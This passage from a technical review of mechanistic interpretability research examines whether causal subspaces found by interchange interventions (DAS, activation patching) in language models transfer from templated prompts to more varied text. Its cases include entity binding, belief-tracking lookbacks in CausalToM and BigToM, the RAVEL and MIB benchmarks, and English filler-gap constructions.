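The paper's abstract describes this as generalization to "open-ended text interleaved with entity groups". The filler is still far from natural text, because the researchers wrote it to contain nothing that a model would need to bind, so it adds distance between the groups without adding competing entities. In a news report, the sentences between two mentions of a person are usually about other people, places and objects, each with its own attributes. The reporter may also call the same person "she" or "the minister", or write that she has moved to another city, which makes it unclear what counts as the third group.

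The padding experiment on shorter lists makes this limitation more serious. It showed that the number of groups affected the model more than the number of tokens did, but the filler test changes only the number of tokens.

In both tests, the researchers also repeated full-vector patching on the new prompts. They had not learned a subspace for any of the three variables, so they could not test whether a frozen one still worked. They also did not report how well the formula, with the weights fitted on the music task, predicted the answers on prompts with filler. The site and the general pattern of effects carried over. An alignment learned on plain lists and then frozen might well fail for the early groups in lists with filler, because so much positional information disappeared there.

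### Reusing markers and subspaces in other contexts

Feng and Steinhardt came closer to a frozen-alignment test in 2023, though with only three pairs. They removed LLaMA 30B's own markers from prompts about people and capitals, then inserted markers estimated on a different task.

| Task that supplied the markers | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 88% |
| All people listed before all countries | 87% |
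| Fruits | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| Random directions | 31% |

Chance accuracy is 33%. The markers transferred well between similar tasks but poorly from the biographies, where the attributes were several tokens long. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. The test still required labelled prompts from the capitals task to remove the original markers.

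Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, tried something similar with longer texts, in which each person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. They used regression to find a subspace that records which person and which kind of attribute a word belongs to. A subspace learned in one of their five subject areas worked unevenly in the others. It worked better after they shifted the activations by the average difference between the two areas, but computing that shift requires labelled examples from the new area. They measured this transfer with probing, not swaps.

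Dai's team had a language model rewrite their texts in more natural prose, but they still call the data "synthetic and controlled". In an appendix, they looked for the same signal in a dataset of real documents and found it when the passages resembled the training examples.

Most later work still uses artificial prompts. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) repeats the three-way swaps on models that encode token positions in different ways, again using synthetic samples. The binding test in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still has only two pairs, though it uses new names and objects for scoring.

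*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) uses more varied text. Each prompt contains eight four-sentence character descriptions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that each imply a trait, such as patience, without naming it. The study does not test the three retrieval mechanisms, but it includes a sentence type that the list format leaves out. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the model has to bind "food" to two people and two actions. The open-weight models tested did little better than chance on such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could interpret them. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that newer models may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding. If so, an account based on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 may not fully describe them, even on simple lists.

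## Characters' beliefs in short stories

To answer a question about a story character's beliefs, a model also has to match people with things, but the right answer may differ from the facts of the story. Psychologists test this ability, which is part of *theory of mind*, with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble, and the correct answer is the basket.

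Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out an algorithm that language models use to answer questions about characters' beliefs in templated stories, then looked for it in an existing benchmark. The models seemed to use the same algorithm there, but the subspaces found with the templated stories did not transfer.

### Two characters and two containers

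The templated stories form a dataset called CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?"

The prompt tells the model that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. Bob's belief about the cup is therefore "unknown", unless the story adds that he can observe Carla's actions. The dataset has four templates, filled from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

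Most experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. It answered 95% of the questions correctly for stories without information about who could see whom, and 92% for stories with it. Most of the smaller models tested did much worse. Each swap experiment used 80 pairs of stories for which the model had answered the questions correctly.

### The lookback algorithm

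A language model processes the story before the question. When it reaches "coffee", the question could still be about Carla, the cup or something else. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model therefore stores labels that it can use later to find the right word.

The labels are *ordering IDs*, markers that record whether a character, container or drink came first or second of its kind. The model makes two copies of a marker. One copy, the *address*, sits next to some information that may be useful later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the later token where the model needs that information. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. The researchers call this a *lookback*, and a question about Carla's cup takes two:

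1. **Binding lookback.** At "coffee", the model has stored the markers for "Carla" and "cup" as an address, with the marker for "second drink" as the payload. The question supplies a matching pointer, which brings "second drink" to the last token.
2. **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as the pointer. It matches an address at "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

This high-level model retrieves everything by order, which fails in the middle of long lists but can work with only two drinks.

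### One swap, step by step

The base is the story above, with the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The right answer is "coffee", the second drink. The source has the same question, but its story reverses the order and uses new drinks. For example, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The right answer for this source is "tea", the first drink.

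The researchers swap the full vector at the last token, the colon after "Answer", one layer at a time. The model's answer after the swap depends on what that token's vector encodes at that layer.

| What the last token holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The right drink's place in the story ("first") | beer |
| The drink itself | tea |
| "Carla" or "cup" | coffee |
| Nothing that affects the answer | coffee |

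Swapping any layer from 34 to 52 made the model consistently answer "beer". Swapping a layer after 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to fetch the drink between layers 52 and 56, and to hold only a pointer to it before that. "Beer" is strong evidence for the pointer because it is not the right answer to either prompt.

The results were the same when the researchers swapped only a subspace, which they found with a different method from DAS. They recorded the site's activations on 500 prompts and computed the singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions that together describe how those activations vary. They then used gradient descent to choose which directions to swap, with 80 pairs for training and another 80 for validation.

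Further swaps located the other parts of the algorithm. The markers for characters and containers were at those words' own tokens in layers 20–34, and the binding lookback's address and payload were at the drink tokens in layers 33–38.

In one of these experiments, researchers swapped the markers at the character and container tokens. This changes both the address and the pointer, which still match, so the model's answer should stay the same. If the drink tokens are also frozen at their original values, only the pointer changes, and the model should name the other drink. Both predictions held. A simpler account, in which the character's token leads directly to the drink, would not explain why the drink tokens have to be frozen for the answer to change.

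When the story specifies who can see whom, the model seems to use another lookback to update the observer's beliefs with what the observed character did. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what this lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the observed character's marker.

Full-vector patching gave similar results in two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers also tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. None of the three models could consistently answer questions about these stories when the text specified who could see whom. All three models could answer them when the text left that information out, and the results of swaps in Qwen2.5-14B again matched the algorithm.

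### The same swaps on BigToM

BigToM, a benchmark from *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023), tests models' answers and was not designed for causal analysis. The researchers wrote an outline with slots for a character's wish, action and belief, and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled the outline 200 times with one sentence per slot, and the researchers combined the sentences into 5,000 test items.

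In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. If Noor sees this, she believes the pitcher holds almond milk. Otherwise she still believes it holds oat milk.

BigToM is therefore templated too, but in its plots. Its settings and wording vary far more than CausalToM's, though nearly every story centers on one main character and one change. Prakash and colleagues write that the mechanism "transfers to real-world benchmarks", but "real-world" is too strong a term for a benchmark with such uniform plots.

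The stories are also hard to alter one element at a time. In one, someone opens a gate and a flood follows, so a matched story in which the gate stays closed but the flood still happens makes no sense. The researchers could therefore repeat only some of their experiments. They report no BigToM version of the swaps at the drink tokens that they had used to locate the binding lookback's address and payload. Most of their evidence from these stories concerns the answer lookback.

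The researchers tested the pointer by pairing unrelated stories. The base might be Noor's story, whose answer is "almond milk", the second of its two possibilities, and the source might be a story whose answer is "thrilling plot", the first of its two. If the vector copied from the source is a pointer to the first possibility, the model should answer "oat milk". If the vector already holds the answer, the model should answer "thrilling plot". Both results occurred, at nearly the same layers as before.

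| What the researchers swapped | Layers, CausalToM | Layers, BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, pointer to the answer | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Last token, retrieved answer | after 56 | after 59 |
| Sentence about what a character sees | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question and answer tokens, for visibility | after 31 | after 26 |

The "oat milk" result is the most convincing, since nothing in the source story relates to milk. The matching layers are weaker evidence, because a model may well retrieve words from its prompt at about the same depth on many tasks, whatever steps come before.

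It is also unclear whether the BigToM pointer marks order. In Noor's story, the first possibility is the outdated one, so a vector that meant "this belief is out of date" would produce "oat milk" just as a vector that meant "first" would. The basic CausalToM stories don't have this ambiguity, because nobody changes what is in a container.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, point out the same ambiguity in their own false-belief stories. They separated the two readings with short Python programs in which a variable either keeps an old value or follows a change. In Qwen2.5-14B, the attention heads they studied tracked the answer's position much less closely than whether the value was outdated. Llama-3-70B may work differently on BigToM, but the swaps there cannot show which signal it uses.

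### Shared roles in different subspaces

At the end of the BigToM appendix, Prakash and colleagues report that the pointer has the same role in both datasets, at the same token and in nearly the same layers, but that the subspaces representing it "differ significantly". They leave the study of these "shared semantics across distinct subspaces in different distributions" to future work.

The finding is compatible with the matching layer ranges, because full-vector patching moves the pointer regardless of which directions encode it. So its success on both datasets is not evidence that the pointer occupies the same subspace in each.

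Suppose a researcher learns the pointer's subspace on CausalToM and applies this frozen alignment to Noor's story. If the BigToM pointer lies entirely outside that subspace, the swap leaves the base's own pointer in place and the model still answers "almond milk". Every swap in this experiment should change the answer, so IIA would be 0%, even though swapping the full vector at the same site succeeds. Refitting the alignment could still give a high IIA, but a monitor that read the CausalToM subspace would detect nothing about what Noor believes, even at the right token and layer.

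The paper does not show that this extreme case occurs. It reports neither how much the subspaces overlap nor the IIA of one dataset's subspace on the other. A subspace can still do well on a frozen test when the two subspaces differ greatly. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found this with much simpler sentences in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They used DAS to learn one subspace for stated beliefs ("Anna believes the cup is blue") and another for beliefs the model had to infer from what a character saw. Each subspace had eight directions, and only about three overlapped substantially. In models without instruction tuning, each subspace nevertheless controlled the other kind of belief 74% to 97% as well as its own. Transfer was less even in an instruction-tuned Qwen model, where it fell to 47% one way.

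The search method may account for some of the difference between CausalToM and BigToM, since it chooses among directions computed from recorded activations, which vary with the dataset.

Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results "preliminary evidence" because they could not repeat all the experiments. The description is accurate, since the results suggest that the model retrieves the answer in two stages in both datasets, but do not establish whether it binds characters to objects in the same way or what the pointer encodes.

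### Frozen directions in later work

None of the 2026 follow-up studies described here applies a CausalToM subspace to BigToM, but several test frozen directions on text that differs in other ways.

Steele and colleagues also found a subspace at the end of the question that controls whether the model reports a character's belief or the truth. They learned the subspace on prompts that used "believes", and it still worked in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the prompt used "reckons" or "is convinced".

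In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied other contexts as well as belief. They learned a subspace on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it unchanged to statements about beliefs, the past or a painting. On a scale where 0 is a random subspace and 1 is full control in the original kind of context, transfer averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three models of about three billion parameters. Most of these tests use one-sentence templates about colours, and Steele, Wen and Han note that "fully naturalistic text remains open".

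Sahin and colleagues varied the content much more. They computed the directions in which the outputs of 22 attention heads differ between outdated and current information, separately for beliefs, photographs and Python variables. On belief questions, the photograph directions had 111% of the belief directions' effect, and the code directions had 75%. Transfer was weaker the other way. The belief directions had 68% of the photograph directions' effect on photograph questions, and 36% of the code directions' effect on code.

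These results make it less likely that every change of subject matter requires a new subspace. But the stories came from three templates with two possible answers each, and the researchers have not tried more varied plots, which may also be too hard for the models. Sahin and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the main CausalToM model, scored 0% on adversarially chosen stories.

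The test closest to the BigToM puzzle uses lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and does not involve beliefs. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) studied pointers that identify these facts by their order. Zhou measured how the vector at the last token changes when the question moves from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. If the model is asked about the first fact in a new list, adding the average change from first to second to this vector should make it answer with the second fact.

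Zhou then applied the same directions, unchanged, to paragraphs of 37 to 87 words. These paragraphs state the four facts with different verbs and have unrelated sentences in between. Some sentences name the food before the person, which none of the example phrasings in the earlier work on lists do. The table shows how often the model named the intended food.

| Model | Lists, frozen direction | Paragraphs, frozen direction | Paragraphs, their own change |
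|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 44.5% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.2% | 42.4% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 14.0% | 83.1% |

Random directions never worked, so part of the pointer transfers from lists to prose. The last column uses the change measured in the tested paragraph itself, and it shows that the information is almost always at the site, although the frozen direction captures only some of it.

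Learning the direction on paragraphs did not help. In Qwen, a direction learned on paragraphs succeeded in 40.2% of cases on other paragraphs, compared with 44.0% for one learned on lists with the same names and foods. A single average direction therefore seems to fit paragraphs less well than lists, whether it was learned on lists or on paragraphs.

Even when lists share a template, replacing a full vector can change the answer far more often than adding a shared direction. In layers 17 to 21 of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the last token's full vector with one from another list changed the answer to the intended fact in 30% to 36% of cases. Adding the average direction at those layers did so in under 1%.

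## Facts about entities and multiple-choice questions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fitted an alignment first and then decided how, if at all, to test it on other inputs. Two benchmarks instead make held-out inputs part of the score. One covers facts, such as which continent Paris is in. The other applies the same high-level model to both real school-science questions and artificial ones.

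### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether methods such as DAS can find the part of a language model's activations that holds one attribute of an entity and no others. For a city, the attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

Suppose the source is "Tokyo is a large city" and the researcher swaps the continent subspace at the last token of the city's name. If the base is "Paris is in the continent of", the model should answer "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". A subspace that held everything about the city would pass the first test but fail the second, because the model would answer "Japanese".

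There is a score for each requirement:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
- **Isolation** is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two.

RAVEL also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its templates include plain sentences, lists of worked examples and fragments of structured data. The base in a swap is always a template, but the source can be either a template or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the entity. RAVEL therefore uses some ordinary text in its swaps, unlike the studies of names, prices and lists. The published scores combine results from both kinds of source.

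The main experiments used Llama2-7B. Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which this model was most accurate. This left 2,800 entities, and the model's accuracy after the selection was 94% to 97%. Researchers who study another model have to select entities and templates again. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that a later version of RAVEL, in the SAEBench benchmark, has entities and templates chosen for Gemma-2-2b.

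### New entities or new templates

RAVEL's *entity* split tests new entities in familiar templates, and its *context* split tests familiar entities in new templates. Each split uses half of its entities or templates for fitting, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test. Both are frozen-alignment tests, but neither changes the entities and the templates together.

Ordinary DAS optimises only the cause score. Huang and colleagues introduced *multi-task DAS*, which also penalises changes to the other attributes:

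loss = L(target attribute takes the source's value) + (1/m) · Σ L(other attribute keeps the base's value)

Here L is the same log-probability loss as in DAS, and the sum runs over the m other attributes.

They compared DAS with several other methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive on any given input. An adversarial probe finds the subspace that a classifier relies on most to predict the attribute. Binary masking uses swaps to select whole neurons and also has a multi-task version.

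| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Full-vector patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Binary masking | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task binary masking | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The baseline for these scores is close to 50%, because a swap that has no effect leaves nearly all the other attributes correct and so scores about 95% on isolation. Binary masking scored 49.5% on laureates' birth years in the entity split, although its swaps changed the birth year only 0.3% of the time. Multi-task DAS is the best method on both splits, but it beats the baseline by only about 10 to 16 points.

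Multi-task DAS also involved a trade-off that the average doesn't show. For new cities, it raised the isolation score from 51% to 90% but lowered the cause score from 73% to 57%. The trade-off was much larger for new verbs. Swapping the ordinary DAS subspace changed the past tense 92% of the time but left the other attributes intact only 12% of the time. With multi-task DAS, the figures were 1% and 88%. Llama2-7B probably has no separate variable for past tense that can change while the verb stays the same.

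How well an alignment transfers to new entities depends heavily on the attribute. The table gives the cause scores of multi-task DAS and the accuracy of probes trained to read each attribute from the activations.

| Attribute | Cause, new entities | Cause, new templates | Probe, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 69% | 65% | 96% |
| City's country | 66% | 71% | 78% |
| City's language | 52% | 20% | 60% |
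| Laureate's field | 58% | 72% | 82% |
| Laureate's country of birth | 28% | 73% | 63% |
| Laureate's birth year | 2% | 12% | 1% |
| Object's colour | 20% | 62% | 49% |

With familiar entities in new templates, the probes scored 99% or 100% on every attribute, even birth year. A probe can do this by memorising each laureate's birth year, which doesn't help with laureates it hasn't seen. An alignment might similarly learn facts about particular entities instead of finding where the model stores an attribute. The Pythia result was similar, in that an untrained model's perfect score disappeared when the researchers changed the names.

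New templates are sometimes the harder test, though. For a city's language, the cause score was much lower on new templates, and ordinary DAS also dropped, from 74% to 54%. A single figure for "generalisation" would hide this difference between the two splits. *Bucketing the Good Apples* later sorted inputs for the same attribute by whether the alignment worked.

Some attributes were hard to change separately. Changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were linked in the same way. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues compared had trouble separating these pairs, despite their different training objectives, so the difficulty probably lies in Llama2-7B rather than in the search. The high-level model treats a city's attributes as independent variables, but Llama2-7B may partly derive the language from the country. If so, a low isolation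 score would be evidence against the high-level model, and a better search would not raise the score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines part of RAVEL with other tasks. Its causal-variable track compares methods for finding a given variable in a language model. Entrants submit a location in the model and a transformation of the activations there, such as a DAS rotation, and the organisers score the submissions on a private test set.

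| Task | Variables | Models in the baseline tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | Position and identity of the repeated name | GPT-2 small |
| Two-digit addition | Whether to carry a one | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Colour questions | Position and letter of the right option | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
| School-science questions | Position and letter of the right option | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
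| RAVEL's cities | Continent, country, language | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |

The held-out data are a stricter test of generalisation for some tasks than for others. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Mueller and colleagues divided the names, places, objects and 43 sentence frames into separate groups, so the private test set has new frames as well as new words. The held-out colour questions are about different objects but keep the same wording.

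Because the test set is private, entrants can't choose a site after seeing the test scores, as was possible in the Alpaca tests. The published baseline results for the best layer still have this weakness, so Mueller and colleagues also give an average over layers.

DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoders did no better than whole neurons. But even DAS found little sign of the carry variable in addition. A site with no influence would score about 25%, because a quarter of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The best layer reached an IIA of 35% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly. An obvious algorithm and templated prompts, both of which addition has, therefore do not guarantee a good fit.

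### Colour questions and science questions

The colour questions contain their own answers. One states that salmon meat is pink, then asks what colour salmon meat is and offers four options. The set has only 260 questions, which are meant to separate the skill of answering multiple-choice questions from subject knowledge.

The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of grade-school exam questions that other researchers assembled to test AI systems' knowledge. One question is how a tiger gets its stripes. The answer, "from its parents", is among the options, but identifying it as correct requires factual knowledge. Mueller and colleagues ran the causal-variable baselines on the easier of ARC's two parts.

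The high-level model is the same for both sets. It finds the position of the correct option, from one to four, and then looks up the letter at that position. The source input has the same question as the base input, but a different order of options, different letters, or both.

| | Colour question | Science question |
|---|---|---|
| Options in the base | A gray, B black, C white, D pink | A environment, B food, C offspring, D parents |
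| Answer to the base | D | D |
| Options in the source | E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | D food, H parents, M environment, E offspring |
| Answer to the source | F | H |
| Base with the source's position | C | B |
| Base with the source's letter | F | H |

When both the order and the letters change, as here, the swap can distinguish a subspace that holds the right option's position from one that holds the finished answer. If only the letters changed, the right option would stay in the same place, so swapping its position should not change the answer.

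IIA gives the three kinds of pair equal weight, so a site with no influence would score 33% for the position variable. *PLOT* (2026), which introduces another method for locating variables, criticises the benchmark and the earlier DAS and Alpaca studies for mixing pairs in this way, and reports separate scores for pairs where the variable changes and pairs where it stays the same.

The table gives IIA at the best layer.

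| Model and variable | Colour, full vector | Colour, DAS | Science, full vector | Science, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, position | 77% | 93% | 74% | 88% |
| Llama, position | 68% | 91% | 72% | 84% |
| Gemma, letter | 100% | 97% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama, letter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The position scores are more informative than the letter scores, because a high letter score is easy to get at the end of the network. The model has already computed its answer there, so swapping the full vector replaces that answer with another.

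For the position variable, DAS scored 5 to 7 points lower on the science questions than on the colour questions. Even the lowest of these scores, 84%, means the swap worked in at least 76% of the pairs where the answer should have changed, so the high-level model fits both sets fairly well.

Mueller and colleagues ran a refitted-alignment test, training one set of alignments on about 300 colour examples and another on about 9,000 science examples. Their results show that each dataset has a subspace that behaves like the position variable, but not that it is the same subspace in both. A frozen test would be more practical here than for most natural text, because both datasets have the same layout and the position variable has a known value for every question.

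The shared layout also limits what the comparison shows about natural language. The high-level model treats the step from question to position as a lookup table and doesn't explain how the language model retrieves the fact that tigers inherit their stripes. The varied wording of the exam questions affects only this step. The swaps test the next step, from position to letter, which uses a list of four labelled options in both sets.

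The scores also leave out questions that are hard for the model, because Mueller and colleagues kept only examples where it answered both the base and the altered versions correctly. Gemma answered 55% of the science questions correctly when they had reordered options and random letters, so its scores can cover at most about that share. Llama answered 85% correctly.

### Results since the benchmark's release

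*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that methods using non-linear functions substantially improved results on the causal-variable track. Such functions can also fit untrained networks, but the benchmark's score does not use an untrained copy of each model as a control.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, kept to linear subspaces and changed the training signal. DAS needs to know the right answer after each swap. Their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one the swap should produce. For a multiple-choice question, they measure the model's own preference among the four positions:

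qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the label of option i. If it gives 70% to the second label and 5% to each of the others, q is about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). They then train the subspace so that, after a swap, the model's preferences on the base match those it had on the source.

| Position variable, best layer | Colour, DAS | Colour, new method | Science, DAS | Science, new method |
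|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93% | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| Llama | 91% | 91% | 84% | 92% |

With the new method, Llama scores about the same on both sets. Muratore and Mathis found that DAS performs as well as their method when both get the same amount of data and training. Llama's lower DAS score on the science questions may therefore be due more to limited training than to the natural wording.

The method also removes one reason for using templates, since researchers no longer need to know the right answers. They still need a short list of possible answers, and writing that list requires solving the problem both with and without the carry. On RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many possible answers, the method did worse than DAS.

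To study Gemma's mistakes, Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces in the model on 2,241 science questions, including those it got wrong. They took the base and the source from different questions, so the two no longer shared a subject. On 589 held-out pairs, the swap made Gemma choose the same position as on the source 94.8% of the time.

Gemma answered the source incorrectly in 111 of these pairs. The swap carried over the wrong choice 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The first subspace therefore seems to hold the option Gemma chooses, whether or not it is right. But the subspace trained on correct answers did slightly better on the benchmark's score, which counts only correct answers (71.5% against 70.0%). A subspace can therefore score higher on the benchmark while being less faithful to what the model does when it makes a mistake.

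Muratore and Mathis also ran a frozen-alignment test on the colour questions, changing only the option labels. With lowercase letters in both base and source, every learned subspace scored 100%. When the source had digits and the base had the original letters, the swap succeeded in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base had digits, it succeeded in only 45% to 49%, although Gemma answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly without a swap. DAS subspaces gave similar results.

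The subspace therefore still records the correct option's position when the labels are digits, but Gemma must also use information from elsewhere to answer. A researcher could probably use the frozen subspace to read the position on digit-labelled questions, but would fail about half the time when using it to change Gemma's answer.

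## Grammatical constructions

In the question "What did Ann buy?", a reader takes "what" as the object of "buy", although it comes at the start of the sentence. Linguists call "what" the *filler* and the empty place after "buy" the *gap*. The same dependency between filler and gap occurs in sentences that look different, such as "It was the book that Ann bought" and "The book, Ann bought". In many linguistic theories, all of these sentences share the same underlying structure.

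Researchers can test whether a language model treats different grammatical constructions alike. They learn a direction in the activations on one sentence type, freeze it, and swap activation values along it in another type. This frozen-alignment test is the main experiment, and it changes more of the sentence than the Alpaca tests did.

### Sentence pairs and nonsense answers

The method comes from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, who turned an existing collection of grammar tests into templates for 29 tasks. Each task uses pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one place and should continue differently. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", for example, and "The authors near the senators" with "are". DAS learns a single direction at each site, and the effect of a swap is a log odds-ratio:

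effect = log [ P(base's word) / P(source's word) ] before the swap + log [ P(source's word) / P(base's word) ] after the swap

A swap that changes nothing scores 0. If the base's word is nine times as likely as the source's before the swap, and the source's word is nine times as likely as the base's afterwards, the score is log 81, or about 4.4. But if the base's word goes from 1,000 times as likely as the source's to 10 times as likely, the score is slightly higher, about 4.6, even though the base's word is still the more likely one. These scores are therefore not comparable with IIA, which counts only changed answers.

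Arora and colleagues also tested how much of the effect DAS could produce by itself. They kept the sentence pairs but replaced the right continuations with "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with the grammar. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS had an average effect of 9.95 on the real tasks, compared with 3.42 for a direction taken from a probe. After they subtracted the effect on the nonsense task, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. DAS also found effects in a newly initialised model. Illusory directions like the one Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP may partly explain these results.

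### Seven English constructions

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this method to seven constructions. The variable is whether the sentence contains a filler that still needs a gap.

| Construction | With a filler | Next word | Without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
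| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | . | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
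| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

They studied Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and found similar results in all three. For each construction, the training set contained 200 sampled sentences and each one's partner. They scored the directions on 400 other sentences in the smallest model and 96 in the larger two, and took the best layer at each token.

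The main experiment trained a direction on all but one construction and tested it on the remaining one. The effect was larger than on either of two control tasks. One control was subject–verb agreement, and the other used pairs ending in "ran" or "liked", which also call for a full stop or "him" but contain no filler. Without the second control, a direction that only predicted a full stop might have been mistaken for a filler–gap variable.

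Each construction had one version about a person ("who") and one about a thing ("what"). The regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted to the results for the smallest model implies these average effects:

| Construction and filler type tested | Effect at the filler | Effect at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same filler type | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction left out, same filler type | 2.0 | 10.8 |
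| Construction in training, other filler type | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, other filler type | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, switching to a new construction hardly reduces the effect, but switching from people to things reduces it by about 40%, even within a familiar construction. Grammatical theory doesn't usually give "who" and "what" questions different structures. The researchers compare this result to the *lexical boost* in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if some of the words repeat. The result could also mean that the direction is partly tied to vocabulary, since the switch replaces the filler, the verbs and the expected pronoun together.

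Directions learned on other constructions transferred less well to embedded questions and relative clauses than to the rest. When the researchers trained on one construction at a time, transfer to pseudo-clefts was particularly strong. They suspected that frequency was the reason, so they counted the constructions in 16,622 sentences of web text. They found 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only six pseudo-clefts and six topicalizations. Transfer tended to be stronger to rare constructions, and there was a weak tendency for it to be stronger from common ones.

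Relative clauses and topicalization were exceptions to the pattern. Relative clauses are the most common construction but transferred poorly to the others, while topicalization is among the rarest, yet little transferred to it. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to these constructions sharing few grammatical features with the others. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

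A later experiment went against the frequency account. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) used a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 12. Directions learned and tested on direct questions had an effect of 10.56, and those learned and tested on topicalization had an effect of 9.79. The frequency account predicts better transfer from questions to topicalization than the reverse, but the effect was 6.21 from questions to topicalization and 7.82 in the other direction. This difference disappeared in versions of the model with more training. The effect of people versus things did replicate.

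Transfer was also weak between sentences of different depth. Boguraev and colleagues took directions learned on sentences like "I know who the man liked" and tried them on "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked as far as "nurse", where the model can't yet tell the two types of sentence apart. Their effect dropped at "said" and recovered only gradually toward the last verb. A filler–gap dependency can span any number of clauses, so the effect of a fully abstract variable should not have dropped partway through the sentence.

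### When the gap is not allowed

English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but find "I know what he hates art and loves" odd. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied such sentences in GPT-2 and two other small models. They learned a direction on plain embedded questions, such as "I saw what she got", and applied it unchanged to 33 templates with two verb phrases joined by "and". Swapping activations along this direction had a larger effect in templates where a model more strongly predicted a gap. They conclude that the models use the ordinary filler–gap mechanism in these sentences too, but partly block it in the odd ones.

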